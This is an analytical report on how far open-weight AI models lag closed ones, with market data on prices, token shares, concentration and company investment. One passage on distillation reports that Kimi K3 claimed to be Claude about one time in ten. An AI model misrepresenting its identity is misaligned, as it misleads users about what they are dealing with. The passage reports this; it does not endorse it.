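The next model in the series did not shorten the lag further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. The tests were different, so the lag may not really have increased. But AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

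The same list includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. That lag is longer than the one for models such as K3, but it is the relevant one for people who want to run a model at home.

### Why the answers differ

One reason is saturation, when a test has become too easy to separate the best models. In figures that Mozilla collected, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. The test therefore shows almost no lag, which might mean that the two models are equally good at such work, or that the remaining questions are faulty or depend on luck.

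Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, respond to this by using different benchmarks for three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out tasks. They find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. The lag behind the best closed model could still be steady or even growing, because closed models keep improving after the first one of an era is released. The trend also rests on three data points, and the researchers chose the benchmarks partly by taste.

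Developers can also tune their models to public tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that Chinese open developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American companies, because they want to appear close behind. But Lambert calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their success to that alone. K3's uneven results fit this view. According to Mozilla, K3 came first in a contest in which developers vote on web pages without knowing which model built them. On a test of professional work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which implies that judges would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time.

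Moonshot ran all of K3's launch tests at maximum effort, a setting that puts no limit on how much the model writes before answering. This can raise both scores and costs. On one word-puzzle test that Zvi Mowshowitz cites, K3 came third and cost more to run than Fable. If customers normally use a cheaper setting, the benchmarks may overstate the performance they will get. Allowing for this and for tuning, Mowshowitz thought in July that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. Raschka's later figure was 95 days.

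The lag between closed and open models tends to be longer on long tasks, as AISI found. A model that makes few mistakes in an hour may still fail a day-long job, because one early mistake can ruin the later steps. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a plan, and it had run fewer of the long tests. Long documents cause similar trouble. On a test that required finding several facts in a million-token text, Mozilla reports scores of 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

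These comparisons leave out closed models that nobody has tested in public. A developer may finish a model months before selling it, or never sell it, so its real lead can be longer than benchmarks show. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to selected users. Mowshowitz judged K3 clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. By that judgement, open models were more than three months behind in July.

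Safety measures can make the gap between closed and open models look smaller or larger than it is. A closed model that refuses a biology question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly, which makes its lead look smaller. Open developers also hold back some abilities. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Part of K3.1 Pro's lag in cybersecurity may therefore be deliberate.

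### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude?

Blocking access to closed models could lengthen the lag if open developers keep up mainly by distillation, but it would have much less effect if they rely mainly on their own research. K3 became the test case after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on an industrial scale.

Mowshowitz collects several signs that K3 learned from Claude's answers. One user found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. Its written reasoning often ends with decisions about formatting, as Claude's does. The two models also seem to share a bias, since both rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the question was about investing in Anthropic. These signs make some distillation likely, but they are poor evidence of how much it helped K3, because a model can pick up another's habits from a small amount of text, including answers that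 people have posted online.

Gavin Leech, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that distillation accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. Leech attributed three points of this to imitating a stronger model's answers, five to training material that Moonshot wrote itself and had a stronger model grade, and seven to rejection sampling, in which a model produces several answers and a stronger one picks which to train on. Leech attributed a larger share of the gains, 25%, to tuning for benchmarks. These estimates are not based on an experiment, and they apply only to the benchmark gains, not to K3's overall ability.

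K3's performance may also be less surprising than the launch suggested. K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2, and Moonshot says that changes to its design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computing power into capability. A preliminary ECI score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Distillation could have contributed to that trend, so the score does not rule out that it helped K3, but no extraordinary new source of help is needed to explain K3's performance.

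The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but could hardly have used them in pretraining, the long first stage. Older Claude models had been available for longer. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, estimated that K3 was about eight months behind, judging mainly by its pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks the later stages were closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation.

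Lambert thinks the debate neglects another way of catching up. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces, where a model practises tasks that a computer can check. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and their followers buy them later at a steep discount. Cutting off access to Claude would not stop that trade. Properly measuring how much distillation contributed would require retraining K3 without Claude's answers, and only Moonshot has the means to do that.

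### Where open models stood in early December 2026

For a few weeks in the autumn, an open developer was close to the top. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53.

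Closed developers soon released newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. These scores are not directly comparable with Kimi's 55, because the index or the test settings seem to have changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in October but tied with a model that scored 57 in November.

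Raschka's fixed scale allows a fairer comparison. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points. The best Chinese open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, had 337, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, had 323, which put the two open models almost three months apart.

The difference looks larger on GDPx, a new test of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from any other company, came fifth with 10.9%, and another Gemini 4 model came sixth with 10.1%. No open-weight model in the ranking can have scored above 10.1%, so the best of them solved at most about half as many tasks as GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra and Fable refused some tasks, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it is. GDPx cannot yet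 show how many months open models lag behind either model, because none has reached their scores.

### Pricing power and warning time

The lag is the longest a closed developer can charge for a capability that nobody can download, and closed rivals often end its lead sooner. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable was still ahead of Astra in software engineering. The length of a lead also varies with the customer's work, and a company that mainly builds web pages may see no lead at all. K3.1 Pro's 64 days would be too short for any of the break-even examples in the previous section, while the eight to ten months on private tests would be enough for most of them.

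Lambert concludes that closed developers must keep finding new kinds of work they do clearly better, because many customers would switch to a much cheaper open model. There is still plenty of such work to find. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

For everyone else, the lag gives warning of what will soon be available without the developer's controls. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview first, and about five months later it reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building complete cyberattacks.

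Neither a closed developer planning its spending nor a hospital's security staff should count on the longest estimate of the lag. If the range is four to seven months, security repairs that take six months may come after open models have caught up. A lag of the same length also covers more progress than it used to. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, then by about 16 points in under seven months, to 174 for Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the Fable 5.2 score in *The Epoch Brief*.

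Blocking distillation would lengthen both the period of pricing power and the period of warning. However, a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff may have a very long technical lead without giving outsiders any warning, because they don't know the model exists. If an open developer releases an equally capable model before the closed one becomes public, outsiders will first learn that this level of capability has been reached when the open model is available to download.

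## Market data: prices, shares and turnover at the top

An open model that catches up within months can limit what closed developers charge only if customers are willing to use it. Two widely quoted figures give opposite impressions of how many are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply about 88% of the AI that American enterprises use through APIs in working products. But Mozilla found that eight of the top ten models by tokens processed in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were open-weight. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Whether the market looks like an oligopoly depends on which customers are counted and whether their use is measured by spending or by tokens.

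### Where the 88% comes from

In September 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeated the 88% figure as evidence that a few closed suppliers have too much power. Its writer, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models. The estimate, then nine months old, came from *2025* (2025), the investment firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on how businesses use AI.

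In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 American decision-makers at companies that already used AI how their work was divided between models. It gave more weight to larger users, compared the results with published company accounts where it could, and presented them as estimated shares of spending. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and all others 12%. Open-weight models had 11% of the market, down from 19% a year earlier.

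The firm discloses in its report that it has invested in Anthropic, which it ranks first. It has also invested in OpenRouter, so it has a stake in both competing accounts of the market. These investments do not make the estimate wrong, but the weighting required judgement, and the report gives no margin of error.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. For Menlo's three leaders, the sum is:

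40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

The remaining 12% would add 144 points if one company had all of it, and less if several shared it, so the index lies between 2,770 and 2,914. Four equal firms would score 2,500 and three would score 3,333, so the result is close to the "three, maybe four" firms that Dario Amodei expects. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated, so business spending on AI models is an oligopoly by this measure.

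But the HHI does not reflect which company holds each share. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI fell from 50% of the market in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic rose from 12% to 40% and Google from 7% to 21%. The sum of their squared shares rose by only 77 points, although the market had a new leader. An established oligopolist does not usually lose almost half its share in two years. However, the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, so most of what OpenAI lost went to two other closed developers.

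Market shares differ among other customers. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, put OpenAI's share at 55.3%, Google's at 13.1% and Anthropic's at only 7.3% in September 2025, two months before Menlo's survey.

### Spending, tokens and requests

Vercel runs a gateway that routes requests from applications to models from many developers, and it publishes shares of tokens and spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that four open-weight developers processed more tokens than Anthropic in July 2026 but took in far less money.

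OpenRouter's data show the same split. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens. Weekly volume grew from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Two Chinese news reports on the study, 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) and 爱范儿's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), give the shares for November.

| Marketplace and month | Group | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
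|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic | 30% | 65% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu | 36% | 8.6% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Closed models | 22% | Nearly three quarters |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Open-weight models | 78% | Just over a quarter |

These shares imply that on OpenRouter, a token from a closed model brought in about ten times as much as one from an open model. On Vercel, Anthropic's share of spending alone would put the HHI above 4,200.

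Token counts exaggerate the work of AI agents, which resend the same instructions and files to the model at each step of a task. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending but only 21% of requests, 凤凰网 reports. A cheap model can therefore rise in the token rankings by rereading the same long file repeatedly, even if it does little work that users would pay a lot for.

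Open models also gained by other measures. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests of any developer on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla. Open-weight developers' share of spending on Vercel was below 4% from April to June, then more than doubled in July. Nearly all of the increase went to Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The four largest closed developers' share fell to 89%, after at least seven months at 93% or more. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models' share of tokens on Vercel reached 62% on 22 August, a single-day record that is higher than their typical share.

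Spending is the most relevant measure for Ball's argument, because revenue funds data centres. Token and request counts are better measures of diffusion. Neither marketplace represents all customers. OpenRouter mostly attracts app developers and start-ups, while a large company with its own Anthropic contract has little need for a marketplace. In late 2025 OpenRouter processed just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API averaged 8.6 trillion in October, according to a16z, an investment firm. All these figures exclude downloaded models that organisations such as hospitals run on their own servers. Vercel also values every request at the list price, so it misses any discounts that large customers negotiate.

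### How long leaders stay ahead

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market for AI models "highly oligopolistic" but finds that leaders rarely stay ahead for long. Its "AI Economic Frontier" consists of the cheapest model at each level of quality. In three years the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. The number of developers selling language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

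The OECD's frontier differs from the one in Ball's argument because a small, cheap model can be on the OECD's line if no better model costs as little. Eight developers have models on the line, but that does not mean all eight can build the most capable model. The OECD also had little data on market shares and judged competition largely from prices and benchmark scores.

For data on what customers bought, the OECD cites an earlier study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The study combines prices and token counts from OpenRouter with Microsoft's records of companies that use models through its Azure cloud. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and one works partly for Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

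The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its tokens, and none of them existed in February. Developers' shares changed almost as quickly. Anthropic's peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by mid-year, and in late August xAI took customers from both with a cheap coding model. Open models' share rose from about 25% of tokens in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December. Extrapolating from those last few months would have produced a badly wrong forecast for 2026.

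The most-used open models changed quickly too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in July 2026 the top five models on OpenRouter came from five different Chinese companies. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models together handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. By early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed a single DeepSeek model processing 77.8 trillion tokens a week, almost six times as many as the next model, even after a 28% fall in one week. An open model's share can be split among many sellers, however. Demirer and colleagues found fourteen open models that were each available from at least ten hosts, while most closed models had only one.

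They also calculated the HHI for different kinds of work. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and approached 8,000 for translation. A score of 8,000 requires one developer to have at least 80% of the market. Yet translation customers paid an average of just $0.17 per million input tokens, while those doing search engine optimisation paid $1.40. A developer can evidently dominate the market for one kind of work and still be unable to charge much, presumably because its customers could easily switch to another cheap model.

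Küsters and Kullas, of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, predicted in March 2024 that a "winner-takes-most" market would develop for large general models. In January 2026, they wrote in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) that their concerns about this part of the industry had greatly diminished, because OpenAI no longer led in everything and open models were more competitive than they had expected. They remained just as worried about chips and cloud computing, and warned that the cost of the next generation of models could concentrate the market again. Their evidence is not entirely independent of the 88% estimate, since their figure for Claude's share of coding comes from an earlier Menlo report.

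The OECD's economists have similar worries about the future. One of their examples is the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos models, which gave selected companies an advantage that others could not buy. Market shares and price indices do not measure this kind of power.

### How buyers respond to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by comparing hosts that sold the same open model on the same day, so differences between models could not distort the result. When a host's price rose by 1% relative to its competitors', its token volume fell by about 1.1%. The standard error is 0.22, so the true response could be somewhat smaller than 1%.

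That is a weak response, given that the hosts offer the same model. If customers cared only about price, a host that charged slightly more would lose nearly all of them. But hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some customers.

The researchers concluded that a general price cut would probably reduce total spending in the short run, because customers switch between hosts more readily than they increase their use of AI. On OpenRouter, however, spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, as the average price fell by 84% and paid tokens grew 52-fold. These figures do not refute the estimate, because agents became much more useful over the same period and people would have bought more tokens even at the old price.

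Ball's second step depends on how many customers leave a closed model when an open one gets cheaper. The elasticity estimates don't measure this, because they cover only open models. Some indirect evidence suggests that customers are slow to leave. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took users almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on rival developers' models. On Azure, about half of companies used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. Azure offered few widely used models from developers other than OpenAI at the time, so its customers had less choice than most.

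Küsters and Kullas also cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models had 80% of token use on OpenRouter although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models that were cheaper and at least as good. They judged quality by benchmark scores, so if Claude is better at long tasks than its scores indicate, some of those customers had good reason to pay more for it.

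By mid-2026 customers were switching models more readily. On Vercel, three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their mix of models in July. Frontier models' share of use among American businesses fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to billing data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending (Fortune, 2026).

### How far prices have fallen

Estimates of the fall in prices range from less than half to a thousandfold. They cover different periods and hold different things constant:

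| What was priced | Period | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input for the cheapest model at GPT-4's level | About two years | About 1,000-fold | Demirer and colleagues |
| Input and output for the cheapest GPT-4-class model | 45 months | About 60-fold | Mozilla |
| A range of models, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | Nearly 80% | OECD |
| The average token that customers bought on OpenRouter | January to November 2026 | 84% | 凤凰网 |
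| The average token that American businesses bought | March to September 2026 | 41% | Fortune |

The first two rows seem to describe nearly the same thing, yet differ by a factor of more than 15. Part of the reason may be that Mozilla started with an older and cheaper model, since 45 months before the summer of 2026 was late 2022, when GPT-4 was not yet on sale. The two sources also defined GPT-4's class differently. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, although its direction is clear.

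The OECD's figure, which amounts to prices halving roughly every year, better reflects what a typical buyer gained, because few people in 2026 still wanted a model only as good as GPT-4. Lower token prices do not guarantee a smaller bill, however, because an agent may use many times more tokens for a task than a chatbot did. The OECD warns that the real cost of using AI may be rising.

Prices for the newest closed models have hardly fallen. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and that a new version often cost the same as the one it replaced. Customers of the leading closed developers therefore got better models for the same money. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open ones in 10.5%. On Vercel, the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as other developers' tokens in July 2026,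 up from 3.4 times in June, partly because Claude Fable 5 had returned to the market. Open models gained share over the same period.

The discount on open models is smaller among the most capable models, so customers who can manage with a weaker model save the most. Across all levels of capability, Demirer and colleagues found open models about 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Tunguz, a technology investor, compared frontier-class models in July 2026 and found the median open one only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Mozilla reported that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower.

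On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek, an open developer, raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had cut the price of its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, Tunguz notes. Whether a developer is open or closed therefore does not reliably predict which way its prices will move. DeepSeek's increase probably matters less to customers than a closed developer's would, because other hosts can keep offering the same model at the old price if it covers their costs. They may choose not to, however, and most hosts of K3 charged Moonshot's price when its weights came out.

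### How much of the fall is due to open competition?

OpenRouter estimates that switching to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28% of the fall in its average price during 2026. It attributes another 33% to caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed at a lower price, and 16% to a larger proportion of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. Customers' choice of models mattered even more on Vercel, where the average price fell by 13.6% in July but would have been almost flat if customers had kept June's mix. Some of that shift was toward a cheaper closed model. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42%, mainly because its customers used more of GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family.

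These breakdowns explain why customers paid less per token, not why a given capability became cheaper. A thousandfold fall is too large to come mainly from competition. If GPT-4 originally sold for ten times what it cost to run and competition eliminated the whole markup, the price would fall tenfold. Cheaper production would have to explain the remaining hundredfold.

Better chips explain only some of the fall in prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. If chips halve the cost of computing every two years, the usual reading of Moore's Law, they would account for a little over half of the decline in the cheapest class and about three quarters in the middle one. The rest comes from a combination of smaller models, better software and lower margins. The comparison is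 rough because AI chips need not follow Moore's Law.

Improvements in models and software seem to have lowered the price of one fixed capability much more than improvements in chips. Stanford's AI Index, which Küsters and Kullas cite, found that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Two years of Moore's Law would explain a twofold drop. Some of the software improvements came from open developers, so efficiency and open release are not fully separate causes of the decline.

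Competition also affects how much of a cost saving reaches customers. In the Cournot model with n firms, the price is (a + nc)/(n + 1), so when marginal cost c falls by $1, the price falls by n/(n + 1) dollars. A monopolist passes on 50 cents, and four firms pass on 80 cents. Hosts that sell an open model at cost would pass on the whole dollar. Efficiency therefore made most of the fall in prices possible, while competition from both open and closed rivals helped pass the savings on to customers. None of these studies separates the effect of open rivals from that of closed ones.

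### What a closed-only market would charge

Every recent price in these data comes from a market with open models. A closed developer may keep a price low because an open model already competes with it, or because it expects one within months. Anthropic's 4.4-fold premium therefore does not show what closed developers would charge without open competitors. The premium reflects better models and harder tasks as well as pricing power, and customers who found it too high could choose something cheaper.

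The period after GPT-4's release in March 2023 is the closest thing to a test of whether prices fall without an equally good open model. No open model matched GPT-4 for more than a year, yet OpenAI was already cutting its prices steeply. Competition from Anthropic and Google and falling costs can evidently bring prices down under those conditions. But Meta was already publishing its Llama models, and OpenAI could expect them to improve. Investors were also paying for growth, and few developers needed to make a profit, so the same companies might price differently once they need to make one.

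A more informative test would track the price of one kind of work after the best open model for it became unavailable, while the closed competitors stayed the same. A ban or a licence change could create such a case, but a developer that stopped releasing models would not, because people could still download its old weights.

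## Company records: investment and release decisions under open competition

Dean Ball's argument implies that closed developers will earn less, and so invest less, as open models approach the frontier. Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, open developers have published increasingly capable models. Over the same period, four of the largest buyers of AI hardware more than tripled their capital expenditure, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew even faster.

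### Spending and revenue since DeepSeek R1

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend each quarter. The table shows those totals alongside the main open releases and the revenue of the two closed developers. All amounts are quarterly, and some are calculated from published growth rates or yearly totals.

| Period | Main open-weight releases | Capital expenditure of the four | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
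|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 (July) | $63bn on average | $0.9bn on average | – |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (January), Llama 4 and Qwen3 (April), Kimi K2 (July), gpt-oss (August) | $114bn in the third quarter | $3.3bn on average | $1.4bn in the third quarter |
| January–March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (January) | $133bn | – | $4.8bn |
| April–June 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 (April), GLM-5.2 and LongCat 2.0 (June) | $172bn | $6.7bn | $11.6bn |
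| July–September 2026 | Inkling and Kimi K3 (July) | $210bn | $10bn | $17bn |

The four companies also raised their planned spending for 2026, from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October. Only Microsoft cut its forecast after K3, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Nvidia's sales rose from $39.3 billion in the three months ending in January 2025 to $57 billion in the three months ending in October 2025.

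In February 2026, Epoch AI forecast from past growth that the large cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June that the companies had spent $156.1 billion by Epoch AI's measure, which gives higher totals than Fitzgerald's. The open releases of 2025 had therefore not pushed spending below its earlier trend.

These totals are only a rough guide to frontier investment. An Amazon data centre can run Kimi as easily as Claude, so cheap open models might increase capital expenditure while reducing what Anthropic spends on training. The closed developers' accounts bear more directly on Ball's argument.

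#### Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A week later it added its third-quarter results to the filing, the first to cover the months after K3's release. Revenue grew by 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

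Most of that loss had little to do with competition. Anthropic blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than its long-term contracts, and $2 billion of charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge, recorded because investors' convertible notes had become more valuable.

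One number supports the second step of Ball's argument, that competition lowers margins. Contract discounts and price cuts on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters. If customers had used Claude as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%. Nolan suggests that Anthropic may have been responding to competitors' price cuts, but those competitors include OpenAI as well as the open developers.

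The slower growth is also hard to blame on open models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to users' dislike of several Claude models, concern about how Anthropic retained data from its Fable model, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and perhaps a seasonal dip. Customers were already complaining about Claude's cost before K3 existed. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a chief executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential", yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter.

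Anthropic still has plenty of money to invest despite lower prices. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it doesn't have to delay a training run because of a $600 million discount. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It needs years of very high revenue to meet those commitments, so Ball's argument could still apply to what it and its investors decide next.

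#### OpenAI

OpenAI depends more on investors. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) uses the company's audited accounts and reports a 2025 loss of about $38.5 billion. The $21 billion loss in TechSpot's title is about what remains when revenue is subtracted from the $34 billion of spending, so the larger figure must include charges beyond the cost of running the business.

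OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Revenue grew by about half over the same period, so the operating loss fell from $1.50 to about $1.09 for every dollar of sales. If K3 had been taking customers from closed developers in general, OpenAI would probably not have grown that fast in the same quarter that Anthropic slowed down.

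Investors continued to fund both companies at rising valuations. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026, when it reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in a $65 billion round described in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. OpenAI's $11 billion would cover only about one quarter of operating losses at the latest rate. If investors came to expect open models to hold down its future profits, OpenAI would therefore be affected sooner than Anthropic.

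### What the share-price falls show

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted to R1. They rose about 9% the next day, and by 20 February they were within 2% of their pre-R1 price. Fears about American tariffs then brought down the whole market, and the shares did not pass that price until June.

In early February, days after the January fall in technology share prices, Alphabet (Google's parent company) said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than in 2024. The fall was therefore a poor forecast of spending. Its timing was also odd, since anyone could have downloaded R1 a week earlier.

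The reaction to K3 is harder to isolate because chip shares were already falling. They lost 12% in two trading sessions at the start of July, two weeks before Moonshot announced the model, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026). The main American chip index fell 1.6% on Friday 17 July, the day after the announcement, and 18.2% for the month to that date (van Doorn, *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, 2026). About 17 percentage points of the monthly fall came before that Friday.

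Some companies' shares fell much further that day. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reports drops of 7% for the chip maker TSMC and 9% for SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. Nvidia was down only 1.2% when Gordon wrote. Zhipu, which itself publishes open-weight models, fell the most, by almost 30%. Investors apparently thought a better free model threatened another open developer more than it threatened chip companies.

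TSMC had also just reported its results. On 16 July it raised its budget for new factories, and its shares fell by more than 3% that day. Nvidia lost 2.2%, according to Emerging Europe's *Memory loss*. Ball's claim is about how much companies spend, but a share price reflects the profits that shareholders expect, so it can fall because a company is investing more.

Nvidia fell another 5% on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights (Financial News' *Nasdaq Falls for Fourth Straight Day as Semiconductors Struggle* (2026)). But Moonshot had announced that date eleven days earlier, so investors learned little from the release itself. Semafor's *Chip firms lead tech stocks rout despite blockbuster earnings* (2026) describes a wider worry at the time that technology companies could not sustain their spending on AI. Forced sales made the fall worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Situational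 Awareness, a hedge fund with large bets on AI, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet lenders' demands.

The chip index eventually fell 29% from its June peak but remained about a third higher than at the start of the year. By early August, an exchange-traded fund of chip shares had gained 14% in four sessions (White, 2026, *Semiconductor Stocks Rebound to Lead Stock Recovery*), but it was still roughly 15% below its peak. The fall had so many causes that nobody can say how much of it was due to K3 or when K3's effect ended.

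Nvidia's share price is a poor test of Ball's argument. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) points out that K3 could benefit Nvidia, because running it takes several million dollars' worth of chips. K3 is a greater threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither had publicly traded shares in July.

### Who published, who closed, and why

Companies' release decisions show what they expect to gain from openness. A company that gives away a model it could have sold must expect wide use to be worth more to it than the lost sales, or think those sales would have been small.

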